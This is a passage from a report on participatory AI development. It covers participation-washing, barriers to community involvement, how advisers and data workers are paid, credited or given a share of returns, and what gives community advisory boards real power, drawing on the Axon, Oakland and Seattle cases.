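These counts cover only people who were invited to participate. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) argued that machine learning already had many participants whom nobody had invited, which they called "participation as work". Photographers took the pictures in ImageNet, and people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled them. People also improve models when they sort photographs to prove that they are human, or when their phones send data on traffic speeds. Much of this happens without consent, credit or pay.

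Most of the work in the 2023 review consists of workshops and short projects, which are participation as consultation. In participation as justice, designers and communities form long partnerships that benefit both, with frequent contact and shared decisions. Sloane and colleagues put design justice in this category. They doubted that companies could manage it, writing that it appears impossible to design genuinely just machine learning products under commercial pressure.

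Participation-washing means using a show of participation to legitimise decisions that participants could not change. Sloane and colleagues compared it with older practices in other fields, such as international development, where agencies used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier example, in which colonial governments made local people help enforce colonial rule. In city planning, participation-washing can happen without any intent to deceive. When a city requires a workshop before it grants a permit, a property developer needs only to hold the workshop and gains nothing more by changing the building.

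A company that needs evidence of fairness can get into the same position. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed people at commercial AI labs for *Going public*. One recalled an earlier exercise at the company that ended as "Oh, yeah, we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine." On another project, the same person had been told to "go back and get a different answer" from the participants. The participants presumably gave their real opinions, but the company had a use for only one result.

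Sloane and colleagues traced part of the problem to scale. Software companies make money by selling the same product in new places at little extra cost, whereas consultation is slow and covers only one place. A firm may consult people in one city, sell to fifty more, and easily cite the consultation in those cities too, although nobody there took part in it.

Some practitioners think a little participation is better than none. One told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours of people's time, and that getting closer to users' needs was still a win. The researchers disagreed with this as a general rule. Participation can take people's knowledge and give them nothing in return, strengthen those who already hold power, or take the place of a fuller process. Two hours may be enough to improve the wording of a form, but it is a problem if a project team then presents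 them as the community's consent to the whole system.

### Why developers stop at consultation

Between September 2022 and January 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed nine people at AI labs and three outside experts. Most could list participatory methods but had not used them. The method they mentioned most often was consulting outsiders, usually subject experts, about how useful or usable a product was. The team chose many of the interviewees for their interest in participation, so it is probably even rarer among their colleagues.

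The most common explanation for limited community involvement is a lack of time and money. One interviewee said a company has to invest in a community before needing anything from it. Academics work to semesters, grant periods and publication deadlines. One of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed regretted leaving out a group of stakeholders, but including them could have added years to the project because of formalities such as ethics approval. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a 2026 review of five years of research, reports that most AI teams still lack the resources to engage outside experts or users properly. Privacy and compliance rules also make this harder, and teams that want users to help audit a system are often unsure who has to approve their involvement.

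Practitioners' skills also limit community involvement. Many lab practitioners had no background in social science or community work. In some academic projects, one group dealt with the community while another built the model, so the engineers heard what participants wanted only secondhand. "We just do not have any of the expertise," one researcher said of reaching out to community members directly.

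Often, no one is clearly responsible for participation either. Lab staff told Groves and colleagues that it was unclear whose job it was and that companies did not reward it. Tech Policy Press reported that speakers at a more recent symposium were still discussing how hard it is to find people within firms who will champion it. Researchers also have career reasons to hold back, because universities reward technical novelty and a community may need something simple.

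Secrecy keeps companies from learning from each other. Some interviewees feared that publishing their methods would give away intellectual property or attract bad publicity. As a result, a lab with a good process and a lab with none can look the same to outsiders. Developers of general-purpose models also cannot easily say whom a model will affect before anyone has decided what to use it for. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Participatory AI* that training such a model takes more money and scale than any community process could match. They therefore concentrate on systems that developers adapt from these models for a particular field or community.

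A team may hold one workshop instead of ten because it lacks time, money or skill, but incentives better explain why it keeps the final say over what the workshop produces. Eight of the ten practitioners whom Kallina and colleagues interviewed said that what stakeholders wanted could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with what managers or colleagues already believed. "People are managing egos and careers," one said. Another had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management addressed only the risk to the company's reputation.

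### Missing witnesses

The four interview studies draw on 39 people, all of them researchers, practitioners or subject experts. The studies did not interview community participants, who could say whether anyone had listened to them. The published projects do not fill this gap, since the teams that ran them usually wrote the papers. Kim and colleagues say that future studies should include community groups. They cite an exception, a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues that centred on community organisations. It found that partnerships often failed to meet these organisations' needs because of limited funding and mistaken expectations of what AI could do.

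Without such evidence it is hard to know how much control people want. A designer told Delgado and colleagues that participants could not attend every decision because they have their own lives. That is surely true of many people, but it is the designer's guess. A tenant might gladly give up meetings about screen colours in return for a vote on whether the system goes ahead.

Authors write even less often about refusals and other failed attempts to collaborate. One researcher told Kim et al. about a colleague who had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting any collaborations. Another thought that silence could be a sign of mistrust, since communities associate researchers with whatever their university has done to them before.

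Three of the five researchers also said that nonprofits had stopped using the algorithms built for them. They attributed this to the project ending, their own moves to other universities, or changes in how the nonprofit collected data. Only the nonprofits could say whether they had wanted an algorithm.

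## How are community members paid, credited and given a share of the returns?

People who advise on an AI system give up time they could spend earning money or looking after their families, and the developer may profit from their knowledge long after the last meeting. Developers can compensate them in five ways, which can be combined.

| Form | How it works | What it recognises | What it leaves out |
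|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for time | An hourly rate or fixed stipend, plus expenses | Hours of work | Any value the work creates later |
| Contract with a community organisation | The organisation charges for recruiting, hosting and advising | Trust and local knowledge that took years to build | People outside the organisation, unless it passes money on |
| Named credit or co-authorship | Contributors' names appear on the paper, dataset or product | Ideas and expertise | Money, and anyone who has to stay anonymous |
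| Royalty or revenue share | Contributors get part of the income when someone buys or licenses the data | Lasting commercial value | People whose data nobody buys |
| Stake in the product | The community holds shares or has a contractual right to part of the profit | A part in building the business | Anyone who needs the money now |

Participants gain formal authority only if they have a stake that carries votes. Otherwise, a company can pay them well and still ignore them. *Guidance for Inclusive AI* (2025) comes from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups. In the company-led projects the guidance describes, the company can end the work at any time and keeps control of what it learns.

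### Payment for time

Health researchers in Britain have long paid patients and carers for advice, and their funders publish the rates. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a public funder, raised its hourly rate from £25 to £27.50 on 16 December 2025. Sheffield BRC, a hospital research centre, pays the new rate only on projects awarded since then, so two people doing the same work there can earn different amounts.

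The Medical Research Council (MRC), another public funder, updated its rates in February 2026. Its *Guidance on payment for public partners* sets rates of £27.50 an hour, £82.50 for half a day and £165 for a whole day, in line with what the MRC pays its own committee members for similar work. The day rate is based on six hours, so someone who works eight, including preparation, earns about £20.60 an hour.

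The NIHR had not raised its rates since 2009. Walker and Annand point out in *Why we updated our co-production payment rates (and what it means)* (2026) that prices rose by 61 per cent between then and November 2025, so a £25 fee from 2009 would have to be about £40 to buy as much. Annand's research centre, the Centre for Care, now pays £40 an hour and £240 a day, or £480 for a day that needs a lot of preparation. PIRU's *Payment, recognition and reward policy* (2026) sets £35 an hour for research meetings and £27.50 for training.

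Annand argues that when payment rates stay frozen, only people with secure finances can afford to take part, which reproduces the inequality that involvement was meant to reduce. Walker, who has advised universities as a member of the public, has seen some offer little more than tea and biscuits or a shopping voucher.

The Partnership on AI asks developers whether they have budgeted for stipends, travel, childcare, interpreters, internet access and mental health support, but leaves the pay rate and other amounts to them. An older American example, UWSL's *Community Member Compensation Policy* (2021), starts pay at $20 an hour.

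Expenses can matter more than the fee. The Centre for Care will pay up to £38 an hour for a replacement carer. Without reimbursement, someone who received £27.50 an hour for a meeting and spent £38 an hour on a carer would lose £10.50 an hour. Health and Care Research Wales' *Guidance for paying Public Contributors* (2025) recommends reimbursing the actual cost. The MRC may cover childcare, interpreters and support workers if both sides agree beforehand, and it can advance money to people on low incomes who could not pay first and claim later.

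### Benefits, tax and visas

A fee can leave someone worse off if it reduces their welfare benefits. Britain's Medical Research Council advises people on benefits to tell Jobcentre Plus, the government's employment and benefits office, about any such activity, and warns that they may need permission before accepting payment. Cancer Research UK cautions that even reimbursed expenses may count as earnings. ARC EoE, a health research partnership in the east of England, lets people reduce or decline their payment. This protects their benefits, but the poorest member of a panel may then work unpaid alongside colleagues who earn £27.50 an hour.

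Tax and immigration rules add another threshold. Under the University of York's *Guidance on the payment of public contributors to research*, anyone who earns more than £183.50 in a week counts as a casual worker, and the university has to check their right to work. Two full days at the MRC's rate would take a person over the limit. This would be a problem for a project on immigration software, because some of the people it most needs to consult may not have permission to work. Health and Care Research Wales' *Payment for Public Involvement* (2023), which health research bodies wrote in consultation with the UK tax authority, gives guidance on such cases. A small AI team that works across several countries would have to find the equivalent rules for each one.

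### The annotation workshops

Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) set out to build a dataset with activists, journalists and researchers in 35 countries. *Reimagining Data Work* describes how 79 people examined news reports of feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. Participants helped decide which reporting practices were harmful, such as blaming the victim, and many then labelled articles accordingly.

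The team did not pay participants in the first online workshop, in December 2024. It was meant as an introduction, and payment was difficult for the universities to arrange because 113 people had signed up through an open call. Fifty people came. In the next round, participants received $60 for a preparatory meeting and a two-hour workshop, and those who also led small-group discussions received $100.

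Afterwards 28 people went on labelling articles in their own time. Gao and colleagues paid everyone a base of $40, and gave people who labelled five or more articles another $50 to $150. They did not want pay to depend only on output, because reading about murdered women is harder on some people than on others, and because some helped in other ways, such as finding articles or joining weekly discussions.

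Someone who labelled one article therefore earned $40 for it. The most anyone labelled was 60, which works out at little more than $3 an article even at the top payment of $190. Per article, the scheme was much more generous to people who could manage only a few than to the heaviest contributors.

Gao and colleagues considered asking participants how to pay them, but decided that budgets and payment systems left participants too little to influence. By the standards of design justice, leaving them out was a weakness, since few decisions affected them more directly. Gao and colleagues also promised payment for the labelling without saying how much, whereas the MRC states the rate when it offers the work.

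Some of the money also arrived late. The universities had little experience of paying people in so many countries, and researchers had to advance funds themselves. Great Ormond Street Hospital advises against asking staff to do this, for example by having them buy vouchers in bulk and wait for reimbursement. Participants' comments on the payments were mostly grateful, and some people were surprised to receive anything, but Gao and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy participants may have kept quiet.

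### What data workers earn

Companies usually treat labelling as a job, and pay standards for it start from local wages. Partnership on AI (2022) recommends paying at least the living wage where the worker lives. A company that pays by the task should run a pilot to find out how many tasks a person can complete in an hour, including time for reading instructions and checking the work, and divide the hourly wage by that number. If the living wage were $6 an hour and workers completed 24 tasks an hour, each task would have to pay 25 cents.

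Fairwork, which certifies companies' labour practices, requires that AI data workers earn at least the local minimum wage, and gives a higher score to companies that pay the local living wage. Pay must meet these thresholds after subtracting what workers spend on their own internet and equipment. Companies must also pay on time and in full, and can require unpaid rework only if the original was clearly incomplete or fraudulent.

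Business Today (2026) reported that people in India who film themselves cooking or folding clothes to train robots can earn Rs 250 an hour. Karya, a nonprofit that collects speech and other data there, pays Rs 450 (about $5), according to NDTV. The British rate of £27.50 is worth more than six times as much in cash, but Karya's rate is much higher relative to local wages. It is nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, according to Karya's funder, the DRK Foundation, while £27.50 is between two and three times the British minimum.

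Advisers and data workers also have different protections. The NIHR treats its payments as a thank-you rather than a wage, and Walker points out that casual contributors may have no pension or other employee rights. Fairwork expects companies to give employed data workers paid leave, and to let all workers appeal against dismissal and organise collectively. An adviser may therefore earn more per hour than a data worker but have fewer rights. A project could pay the same person £27.50 an hour to discuss what a label should mean and much less to apply it to recordings.

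### Paying a person or an organisation

The MRC does not pay charity employees individually for work they already do in their jobs. It may instead pay the charity, at a rate the two agree in advance. The NIHR's 10 per cent rise does not cover community organisations, according to the University of York's *Payment for public involvement in research rate increase*, so a developer cannot simply apply the hourly rate to them. One British guide recommends at least £100 an hour for charities that help researchers reach their members. An organisation has to pay for its office and management as well as for the person in the meeting.

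A contract with an organisation suits work that no individual can do alone, such as finding people who distrust the developer and supporting them between meetings. The organisation can also negotiate and refuse bad terms for its members, but it may not pass the money on to them. In the hypothetical speech recognition project described earlier, a contract with the coastal speakers' association alone would have left the inland speakers without pay as well as without influence.

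If a developer pays only individuals, the organisation that found them gets nothing for its effort. A contract can pay for both, with one fee for the organisation's work and a separate fund for its members' time.

### Credit without pay

World Wide Dishes, a project to build a dataset of regional food, had no money to pay the people who supplied its data. During a campaign in April 2024, contributors submitted 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, *The Human Labour of Data Work*, 2025). Community ambassadors recruited people in their home regions and helped them with the forms. More than 170 people took part as ambassadors or contributors.

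Hall and colleagues wanted to pay contributors but could not, mainly because they lacked funding. They add that such a scattered network would be hard to pay anyway. They told volunteers how much work to expect and how they planned to use the data, and acknowledged by name those who consented. Ambassadors who belonged to the organising team became co-authors, including two whom the team added in April 2025 for their exceptional commitment.

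Co-authorship was valuable to the nine of the paper's eleven authors who were machine learning researchers, but a credit in an appendix is less useful to a cook. Some contributors phoned their mothers and grandmothers for details of a dish, so relatives who had never volunteered also did unpaid work. The team had to delete submitted images whose ownership it could not establish. It released the dataset under an open licence, which lets others test their models on the data without paying the people who supplied it.

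The lack of money made the ambassadors uneasy. Some became selective about whom they approached, because they were asking friends and family to work for nothing. Others worried that the project was exploiting people's loyalty to their communities. Ambassadors had shown potential contributors how poorly existing AI systems represented their food, and most contributions came from Africa. Hall and colleagues warn against presenting the choice as "participate or be excluded", which can put pressure on people in unpaid projects as well as paid ones.

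Credit works better alongside pay. Gao and colleagues named all their annotators in the acknowledgements. In a survey, participants asked for training, mentoring and public recognition as well as money. Public credit would have to be optional, particularly for people who work on violence and could face threats.

### A share of later income

People who record AI training data for an hourly wage are paid only for the time they spend recording, but a company can use the recordings for years. Policy Circle's *AI training data raises a worker ownership question* notes that current contracts in India rarely give workers a claim on that later use.

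Karya, which started in Bengaluru in 2021, tries to give data workers a share of the returns. It recruits people through local charities, giving priority to the poorest, and sends them tasks through a phone app. It checks each task and then promptly pays the worker through mobile banking, according to the DRK Foundation. Karya sells the datasets to companies such as Google and Microsoft at market rates. On top of a minimum of $5 an hour, workers receive the proceeds whenever Karya resells their data, according to TIME, which describes this as de facto ownership.

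Karya reports paying $1.29 million in wages between January and July 2025, but that total does not show what workers have earned from resale. Royalties depend on further sales, which a company may pay to prevent if it wants a dataset for itself. Royalties also depend on knowing who uses the data, which gets harder each time it changes hands. A right to the proceeds does not by itself let a worker veto a buyer.

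According to the DRK Foundation, Karya's three-year goal was to reach about two million workers and distribute more than $20 million. If every worker were paid, the average would be only around $10, or two hours' work.

The Mozilla Data Collective, a platform that the Mozilla Foundation launched in 2025, lets dataset owners set their own price and conditions. They keep the whole fee, and the buyer pays Mozilla another 5 per cent, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025). If a language association charged $10,000 for a licence, the buyer would pay $10,500. If the association split its fee equally among 200 speakers who made the recordings, each would get $50.

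Owners can also ask for something other than money, or limit who may download the data. The platform's founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, previously worked on Common Voice, Mozilla's free collection of speech recordings. In Entrepreneur UK's *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?*, Lewis-Jong recalls that some organisations wanted large Western labs to pay for a licence, while others wanted to know how a company planned to use the data or preferred an exchange in kind. Some communities elsewhere use licences that keep the benefits local.

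Mozilla Data Collective pays the dataset's owner, who may be an individual, a cooperative, a trust or a company. Under its *Terms of Service*, the licence is a contract between the supplier and the user, so it is up to the supplier to share the fee with the people whose voices are in the recordings. Paid datasets opened to the public on 30 July 2026, according to Pangeanic (2026), a commercial data company and one of the early suppliers. It is too soon to know what communities will earn, and the right to set a price will bring in little money without buyers.

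### A stake in the product

If a community holds a stake in a product, its income depends on the commercial success of the whole product rather than on sales of its data. A developer could grant shares to a community organisation or agree by contract to pay it a percentage of the profit. The Partnership on AI suggests that companies consider "data dividends" for people who contribute to a dataset, and asks whether participants will benefit materially if the product makes money. It also acknowledges that companies seldom share a dataset's financial gains with contributors, except through properly paid jobs.

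Giving a community a stake recognises that it helped to build something of lasting value, but the stake may pay late or never. Many AI products lose money for years, and a share of profit pays nothing until there is a profit, so a percentage of sales would pay sooner.

A stake can also change what its holders want. If the speakers' association had owned a tenth of the hypothetical voice system, it would have earned money when the clinic bought the system for its telephone line, and would have had one more reason to overlook the system's errors with inland speech.

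### Does money buy agreement?

Research ethicists use the term "undue inducement" for an offer so attractive that people accept risks they would otherwise refuse. The worry is greatest where people are poor. NDTV reported that Swarnalata Nayak, an artisan in Odisha who had at times earned Rs 1,000 a month, made Rs 4,000 in a week by recording her voice for Karya. Someone in that position has a strong reason to sign a consent form without questioning it. But cutting the fee would not make her freer to refuse, because she would be just as poor and would be paid less for the same recording.

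People paid by a developer for advice may hold back for a different reason. Partnership on AI warns that participants can feel they have to support a company's suggestions or keep criticism to themselves. A company that dislikes their answers can stop inviting them, and this threat is stronger if they would also lose a regular fee. None of the projects described here tested whether payment changed what people said.

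Payment terms can reduce the pressure on community members to agree with the developer. The developer can pay people for attending, whatever they say, and promise at the start to pay a year's fees even if the group later recommends stopping the project. It can also pay through a charity or funder that has no stake in the result.

### A hypothetical budget

Suppose a developer with an annual budget of £400,000 is building a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about repairs. A panel of eight tenants meets ten times a year, with half the meetings online, and twenty others test the system for half a day each. Panel members get what ARC EoE pays for a two-hour meeting with two hours of preparation, and testers get the MRC's half-day rate. The costs of travel, care, interpreting and staff time are assumptions.

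| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants' panel | 8 people × 10 meetings × £110 | £8,800 |
| Testers | 20 people × £82.50 | £1,650 |
| Travel and internet | 40 journeys × £12, plus 40 online attendances × £5 | £680 |
| Childcare and replacement carers | 3 people × 10 meetings × 3 hours × £20 | £1,800 |
| Interpreter | 10 meetings × 2 hours × £45 | £900 |
| Contract with a tenants' association | 120 hours × £100 | £12,000 |
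| Staff time for processing payments | 60 hours × £30 | £1,800 |
| **Total** | | **£27,630** |

The partnership takes about 7 per cent of the project's budget. Tenants' fees come to £10,450, or 38 per cent of the partnership's cost, so a developer who budgeted only for fees would run short. If the panel earned £40 an hour instead of £27.50, the partnership's cost would rise by £4,000, to just under 8 per cent of the project's budget.

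Meetings cost the same in a smaller project, so the same partnership would take 28 per cent of a £100,000 budget, which a small charity might not be able to afford.

The budget could also cause problems for individual tenants. A panel member who attended a meeting and a half-day test in the same week would earn £192.50, which is over the York threshold for casual workers. The organiser could avoid this by moving the test to another week.

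These fees pay the tenants for their time but give them no share of later income. If the developer later sold the chatbot to other landlords for £200,000 a year, a 5 per cent revenue share would bring the association £10,000 a year, more than the whole panel earns in fees.

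## What can a community advisory board decide?

The eight tenants in that hypothetical budget form a community advisory board, a standing group of community members that advises on a project or, in some cases, decides parts of it. The budget covers their fees but doesn't specify what they can do. Suppose the landlord asks the developer to make the repairs chatbot flag tenants who mention money problems, and the board objects. If the board can only advise, the developer can add the feature anyway. If the developer has to reply in writing and the tenants can publish the reply, adding the feature could embarrass the developer. The board can stop the feature only if it has a veto.

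### Where a board's power comes from

Two boards with the same title can have very different powers, depending on how the founder has set them up.

| Feature | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | The developer picks the members and can dismiss them or close the board | Community organisations pick the members, and the developer cannot remove them |
| Mandate | A press release or an informal promise | A contract or law that lists what the developer must bring to the board |
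| Timing | Members see a finished product | Members see a proposal before anyone builds or buys the system |
| Documents | Slides that the developer has prepared | A right to see contracts, test results and complaints, and someone who can check them |
| Staff and budget | The developer's staff run the meetings | The board has its own money and hires its own lawyer or technical adviser |
| Pay | None | Fees that continue when the advice is unwelcome |
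| Publication | Members keep their advice confidential | Members can publish their advice and their disagreements |
| Reply | The developer thanks the board | The developer gives written reasons, by a deadline, whenever it departs from the advice |
| Veto | None | A binding "no" on listed matters, such as a new use of the data |

If a board has no veto, the developer still makes the decisions, even if the board has every other strong feature. On Arnstein's ladder, such a board belongs at consultation or placation, the fourth and fifth rungs. A board reaches partnership when the developer needs its agreement, and delegated power when community members hold most of the votes.

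The ladder leaves out timing. The legal scholars K. Sabeel Rahman and Jocelyn Simonson ask whether a body acts "upstream", while many options are still open, or "downstream", after earlier choices have ruled out most of them. In *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, Southerland applied their test to boards that review police technology in four American cities. Those boards have left a much fuller public record than company boards.

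### A council that never met

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The company had chosen eight outsiders, including academics, a former US diplomat and the head of a drone company, and planned four meetings that year on subjects such as face recognition. Employees objected most strongly to Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. More than two thousand employees signed a petition against her appointment, and one of the academics resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April.

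Google picked every member of the council, so the argument about who belonged on it began only after the list was public. Google could also end the argument by abolishing the council, because no contract or law protected it.

### Axon's ethics board

The AI Ethics Board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted for several years and had some influence. Its 13 members were experts in fields that included computer science, privacy, policing and civil liberties (Henriquez, 2022, *Axon Ethics Board members resign*). The best-known case in which Axon followed the board came in 2019, when the company said it would not put face recognition on its body cameras, according to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*. It also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media. When the board insisted that communities,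 rather than the police, should be Axon's ultimate customers, the company set up a separate coalition of community leaders to comment on its products.

The board then spent more than a year on a proposal to arm drones with Tasers. In the spring of 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small trial, in which police would use the drone only where they might otherwise fire a gun. Members knew that Axon could ignore them, so they also listed the controls a trial would need and began a public report.

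On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and surround them with live-streaming cameras. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that the company's AI ethics board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings. Nine members resigned, writing in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had begged the company to hold back and that it had broken its commitment to consult them.

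Axon halted its Taser drone plan within days. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, regretted that members had left before the company could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The resignations came amid a public outcry, so the halt cannot be attributed to them alone, but they brought the board's objections to a much wider audience than its 8–4 vote had.

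The earlier successes depended on Axon's continued agreement. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras with facial recognition, which the company had rejected six years earlier.

### Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission

A company can bypass a board it created at little legal risk, but Oakland, California, established its board by law. In 2013 the city was quietly planning to extend a surveillance hub at its port and airport to the whole city, with more than 700 cameras, some in schools and public housing. After protests, the city council confined the hub to the port and airport, and in January 2016 it created a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission with nine members, according to The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021).

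Under a 2018 ordinance, a city department that wants new surveillance technology must give the commission a draft policy on its use and a report on its likely effects. The commission makes a recommendation, and the council decides. The department must then report every year on how it has used the technology, and anyone can sue the city for breaking the rules. The mayor appoints the unpaid commissioners to three-year terms, and the council confirms them.

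The commission had some early successes. At its second meeting, a deputy police chief explained in public for the first time how officers had been locating people's phones since 2006 with devices that imitate a phone mast. The commission drafted a policy that requires warrants and yearly reports, and the council adopted it. A speaker at a 2020 meeting said the police had used the devices dozens of times in 2007 but only three times since the ordinance.

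Commissioners also objected to a $75,000 grant for cameras on private property in Chinatown that would have sent footage to the police. The backers dropped the proposal, and the money went to street lighting. In January 2021 the council adopted the commission's proposed bans on predictive policing, which uses data to forecast crime, and biometric surveillance, which identifies people by their physical features.

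The commission did much worse with cameras the police already had. In 2019 its chair, Brian Hofer, began asking for records on the police's number plate readers. The police told him to file a public records request, as any resident would, and then handed over only some of the records. Those records showed that the FBI had unrestricted access to the scans. The police also admitted that they had kept scans for two years, despite the six-month limit in their own policy, and had carried out no audits for 2016, 2017 or 2018.

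In February 2021 the commission recommended that the police stop using the readers for two years. A council committee instead told the police to supply the missing documents. In September Hofer sued the city as a private citizen.

The dispute returned on a larger scale in 2025, when the police asked to expand a network of about 300 cameras from the company Flock Safety. The commission voted 4–2 against the plan in October, citing data-sharing risks and doubts about the vendor, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). A council committee declined to advance the plan in November. That same week Hofer, by then the commission's former chair, sued the city again, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025).

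In December the full council approved the contract 7–1. Rowena Brown, who had opposed the plan in committee, voted in favour, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025). Local News Matters reported that before the vote, Brown and a colleague had proposed a ban on sharing data with agencies outside the state and five independent audits over two years. The vote went against the commission, but its concerns about data sharing may have helped shape the terms.

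Eight months later the city had still not signed the contract, according to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026). The local reporter interviewed in it did not know why, and mentioned pending lawsuits as one possible reason. The old cameras kept running, but the 40 or so new ones did not arrive. The reporter knew that the network had recorded more than half a billion number plates in 2025 because the ordinance requires the police to publish such figures.

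By the summer of 2026 the commission was approving proposals much more readily. At its June meeting it approved all seven reports or requests before it 5–0, five of them without recorded discussion, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). It found that the benefits of the plate readers outweighed their costs, and recommended letting the police share plate data with two more city departments to catch people who dump rubbish.

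This review covered cameras already in use, so the commissioners were not simply reversing their vote on the Flock expansion. Also, four of the seven people listed in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) for September were no longer members in July 2026. The turnover may have ordinary causes, such as expiring terms, but the mayor and council choose the commissioners and also run the city whose technology the commission reviews.

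### Experts and the people affected

Many of these boards consist of experts, who can catch mistakes that a small team would miss. For example, Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice*, built a tool to help developers follow the European Union's AI Act and asked specialists in privacy law, machine learning and disability for written comments. But a specialist in disability may not be disabled, and advice from such a board gives the people affected no vote.

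In April 2025, OpenAI appointed a temporary commission to advise on the work of its nonprofit arm. One member was Dolores Huerta, who co-founded a farm workers' union, and most of the others had run foundations or public bodies. The commission consulted several hundred people from community groups in California and reported in July, and OpenAI then announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits. The commission mainly advised on how OpenAI should spend charitable money, so its members had no control over ChatGPT.

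In October, OpenAI named an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to advise on how people, including teenagers, can use its products safely. Its eight members were researchers and clinicians in fields such as psychology and psychiatry. None was a teenager or a parent representing a family that a chatbot had harmed. OpenAI kept responsibility for all decisions.

Health research has more experience with including patients on boards. INSIGHT, a British data hub, supplies eye scans for research, including the training of AI. Patients and members of the public sit on its Data Trust Advisory Board, which reviews requests to use the scans before researchers receive them. The hospitals keep legal control of the data, so the board only advises, but its advice comes early enough to stop a project from starting.

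A Seattle ordinance created a seven-member Community Surveillance Working Group and reserved at least five places for organisations that serve communities with a history of heavy surveillance. When Southerland checked in about 2022, only four places were filled. Two members worked for civil liberties or racial justice nonprofits, one was a law student and investigator at a law firm, and one was a manager at Amazon. In San Francisco, nearly all eight members of the Privacy and Surveillance Advisory Board were city officials, and the only member of the public was a privacy lawyer.

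A seat on the board may not be enough if the documents are too technical. Jennifer Lee of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), who sat on the Seattle group, tried to involve more people who had lived under surveillance, but the number of documents and the expertise needed to understand them made this difficult. Another member, Michelle Merriweather of the Urban League, relied on Lee to interpret the reports. Merriweather told Southerland that without such expertise the process would be little more than a "rubber stamp".

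### What went with influence

Boards in these cases did best when they saw a proposal early. Oakland's Chinatown cameras were still only a proposal, and Axon dropped face recognition before it had sold any police force a camera with that feature. But Oakland's commission could not suspend plate readers that officers used every day. In Seattle, where the readers could scan 37,000 plates in a day, the working group asked the city to keep the data for 45 days instead of 90, but the council stayed with 90.

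Early advice is also easier to accept, so these successes may overstate the boards' power. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet that advocates wrote to persuade Portland, Oregon, to adopt a similar law, acknowledges that the Bay Area cities banned face recognition before any department had proposed using it. The bans still bind later officials, but no police force had to give up a tool it valued.

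If no system could run until the board had reviewed it, officials would have a reason to hurry. San Francisco instead let its police keep using surveillance technologies they already had while policies for them awaited approval, so they lost nothing by delaying. About two years after the ordinance passed, only two of the 44 technologies the police had listed had an approved policy.

Access to documents helped only when someone could enforce it. The right to sue in Oakland gave Hofer a way to press for records the commission had failed to get. Opponents understand the value of that right. When San Diego created its own civilian board, the police won an amendment that capped the legal fees in residents' lawsuits, according to Gizmodo's *San Diego Citizens Wrest Control of Surveillance Tech*.

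Even strong legal powers can fail if officials are slow to cooperate. In 2021, Berkeley gave its police board the power to see records and issue subpoenas. In January 2026, two members of the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) resigned, complaining of delays in getting information and of officials who went back on agreed policies. They accepted that the council could reject their advice. The Berkeley Scanner's *Police oversight board members resign* (2026) reports that, according to the city attorney's office, the board's director had sued the city over records without the council's permission.

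None of the four city councils that Southerland studied had to explain why it rejected a board's advice, and neither Lee nor Merriweather could tell how much weight their advice carried. A duty to reply would help, though officials can satisfy it with generalities. When the Seattle group raised concerns about plate readers, the city's chief technology officer answered that existing policy, training and technical limits were adequate. A more useful rule would require officials to answer each recommendation separately, with evidence. On data retention, Seattle officials would have had to show how often investigators needed a scan after 45 days. Oakland's commission looked at a similar question and found that officers made most searches within 48 hours of collecting the data.

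These few cases come mostly from liberal American cities, and nobody has compared otherwise similar boards with and without a given feature.

### Do boards only lend legitimacy?

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in Los Angeles, argues that oversight bodies help entrench surveillance because officials can answer any complaint by saying a community board has reviewed the technology. Southerland, who wants to abolish police surveillance, accepts much of this criticism. Police in the four cities kept using most of the same tools, now with official approval.

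The figures support the critics. By January 2022, seven California jurisdictions had ordinances of this kind. According to *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California*, Santa Clara County had adopted policies for more than 130 types of technology and each of the others had about ten, or roughly 190 in total. Officials had permanently rejected one proposal and had never ordered a department to stop using equipment it already had. Seattle's council had rejected none of the technologies it had reviewed by late 2021.

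The fact sheet presents this as evidence that the laws are practical. It quotes a manager in Oakland's transport department who says the commission's endorsement helped proposals "sail through" the council. Critics could use the same remark to argue that the commission makes surveillance easier to approve.

But a count of rejections misses some of a board's influence. It leaves out proposals that officials withdrew, such as the Chinatown cameras, and any they never made because they expected a hostile review. It also leaves out changes to the rules, which the fact sheet describes as the usual result.

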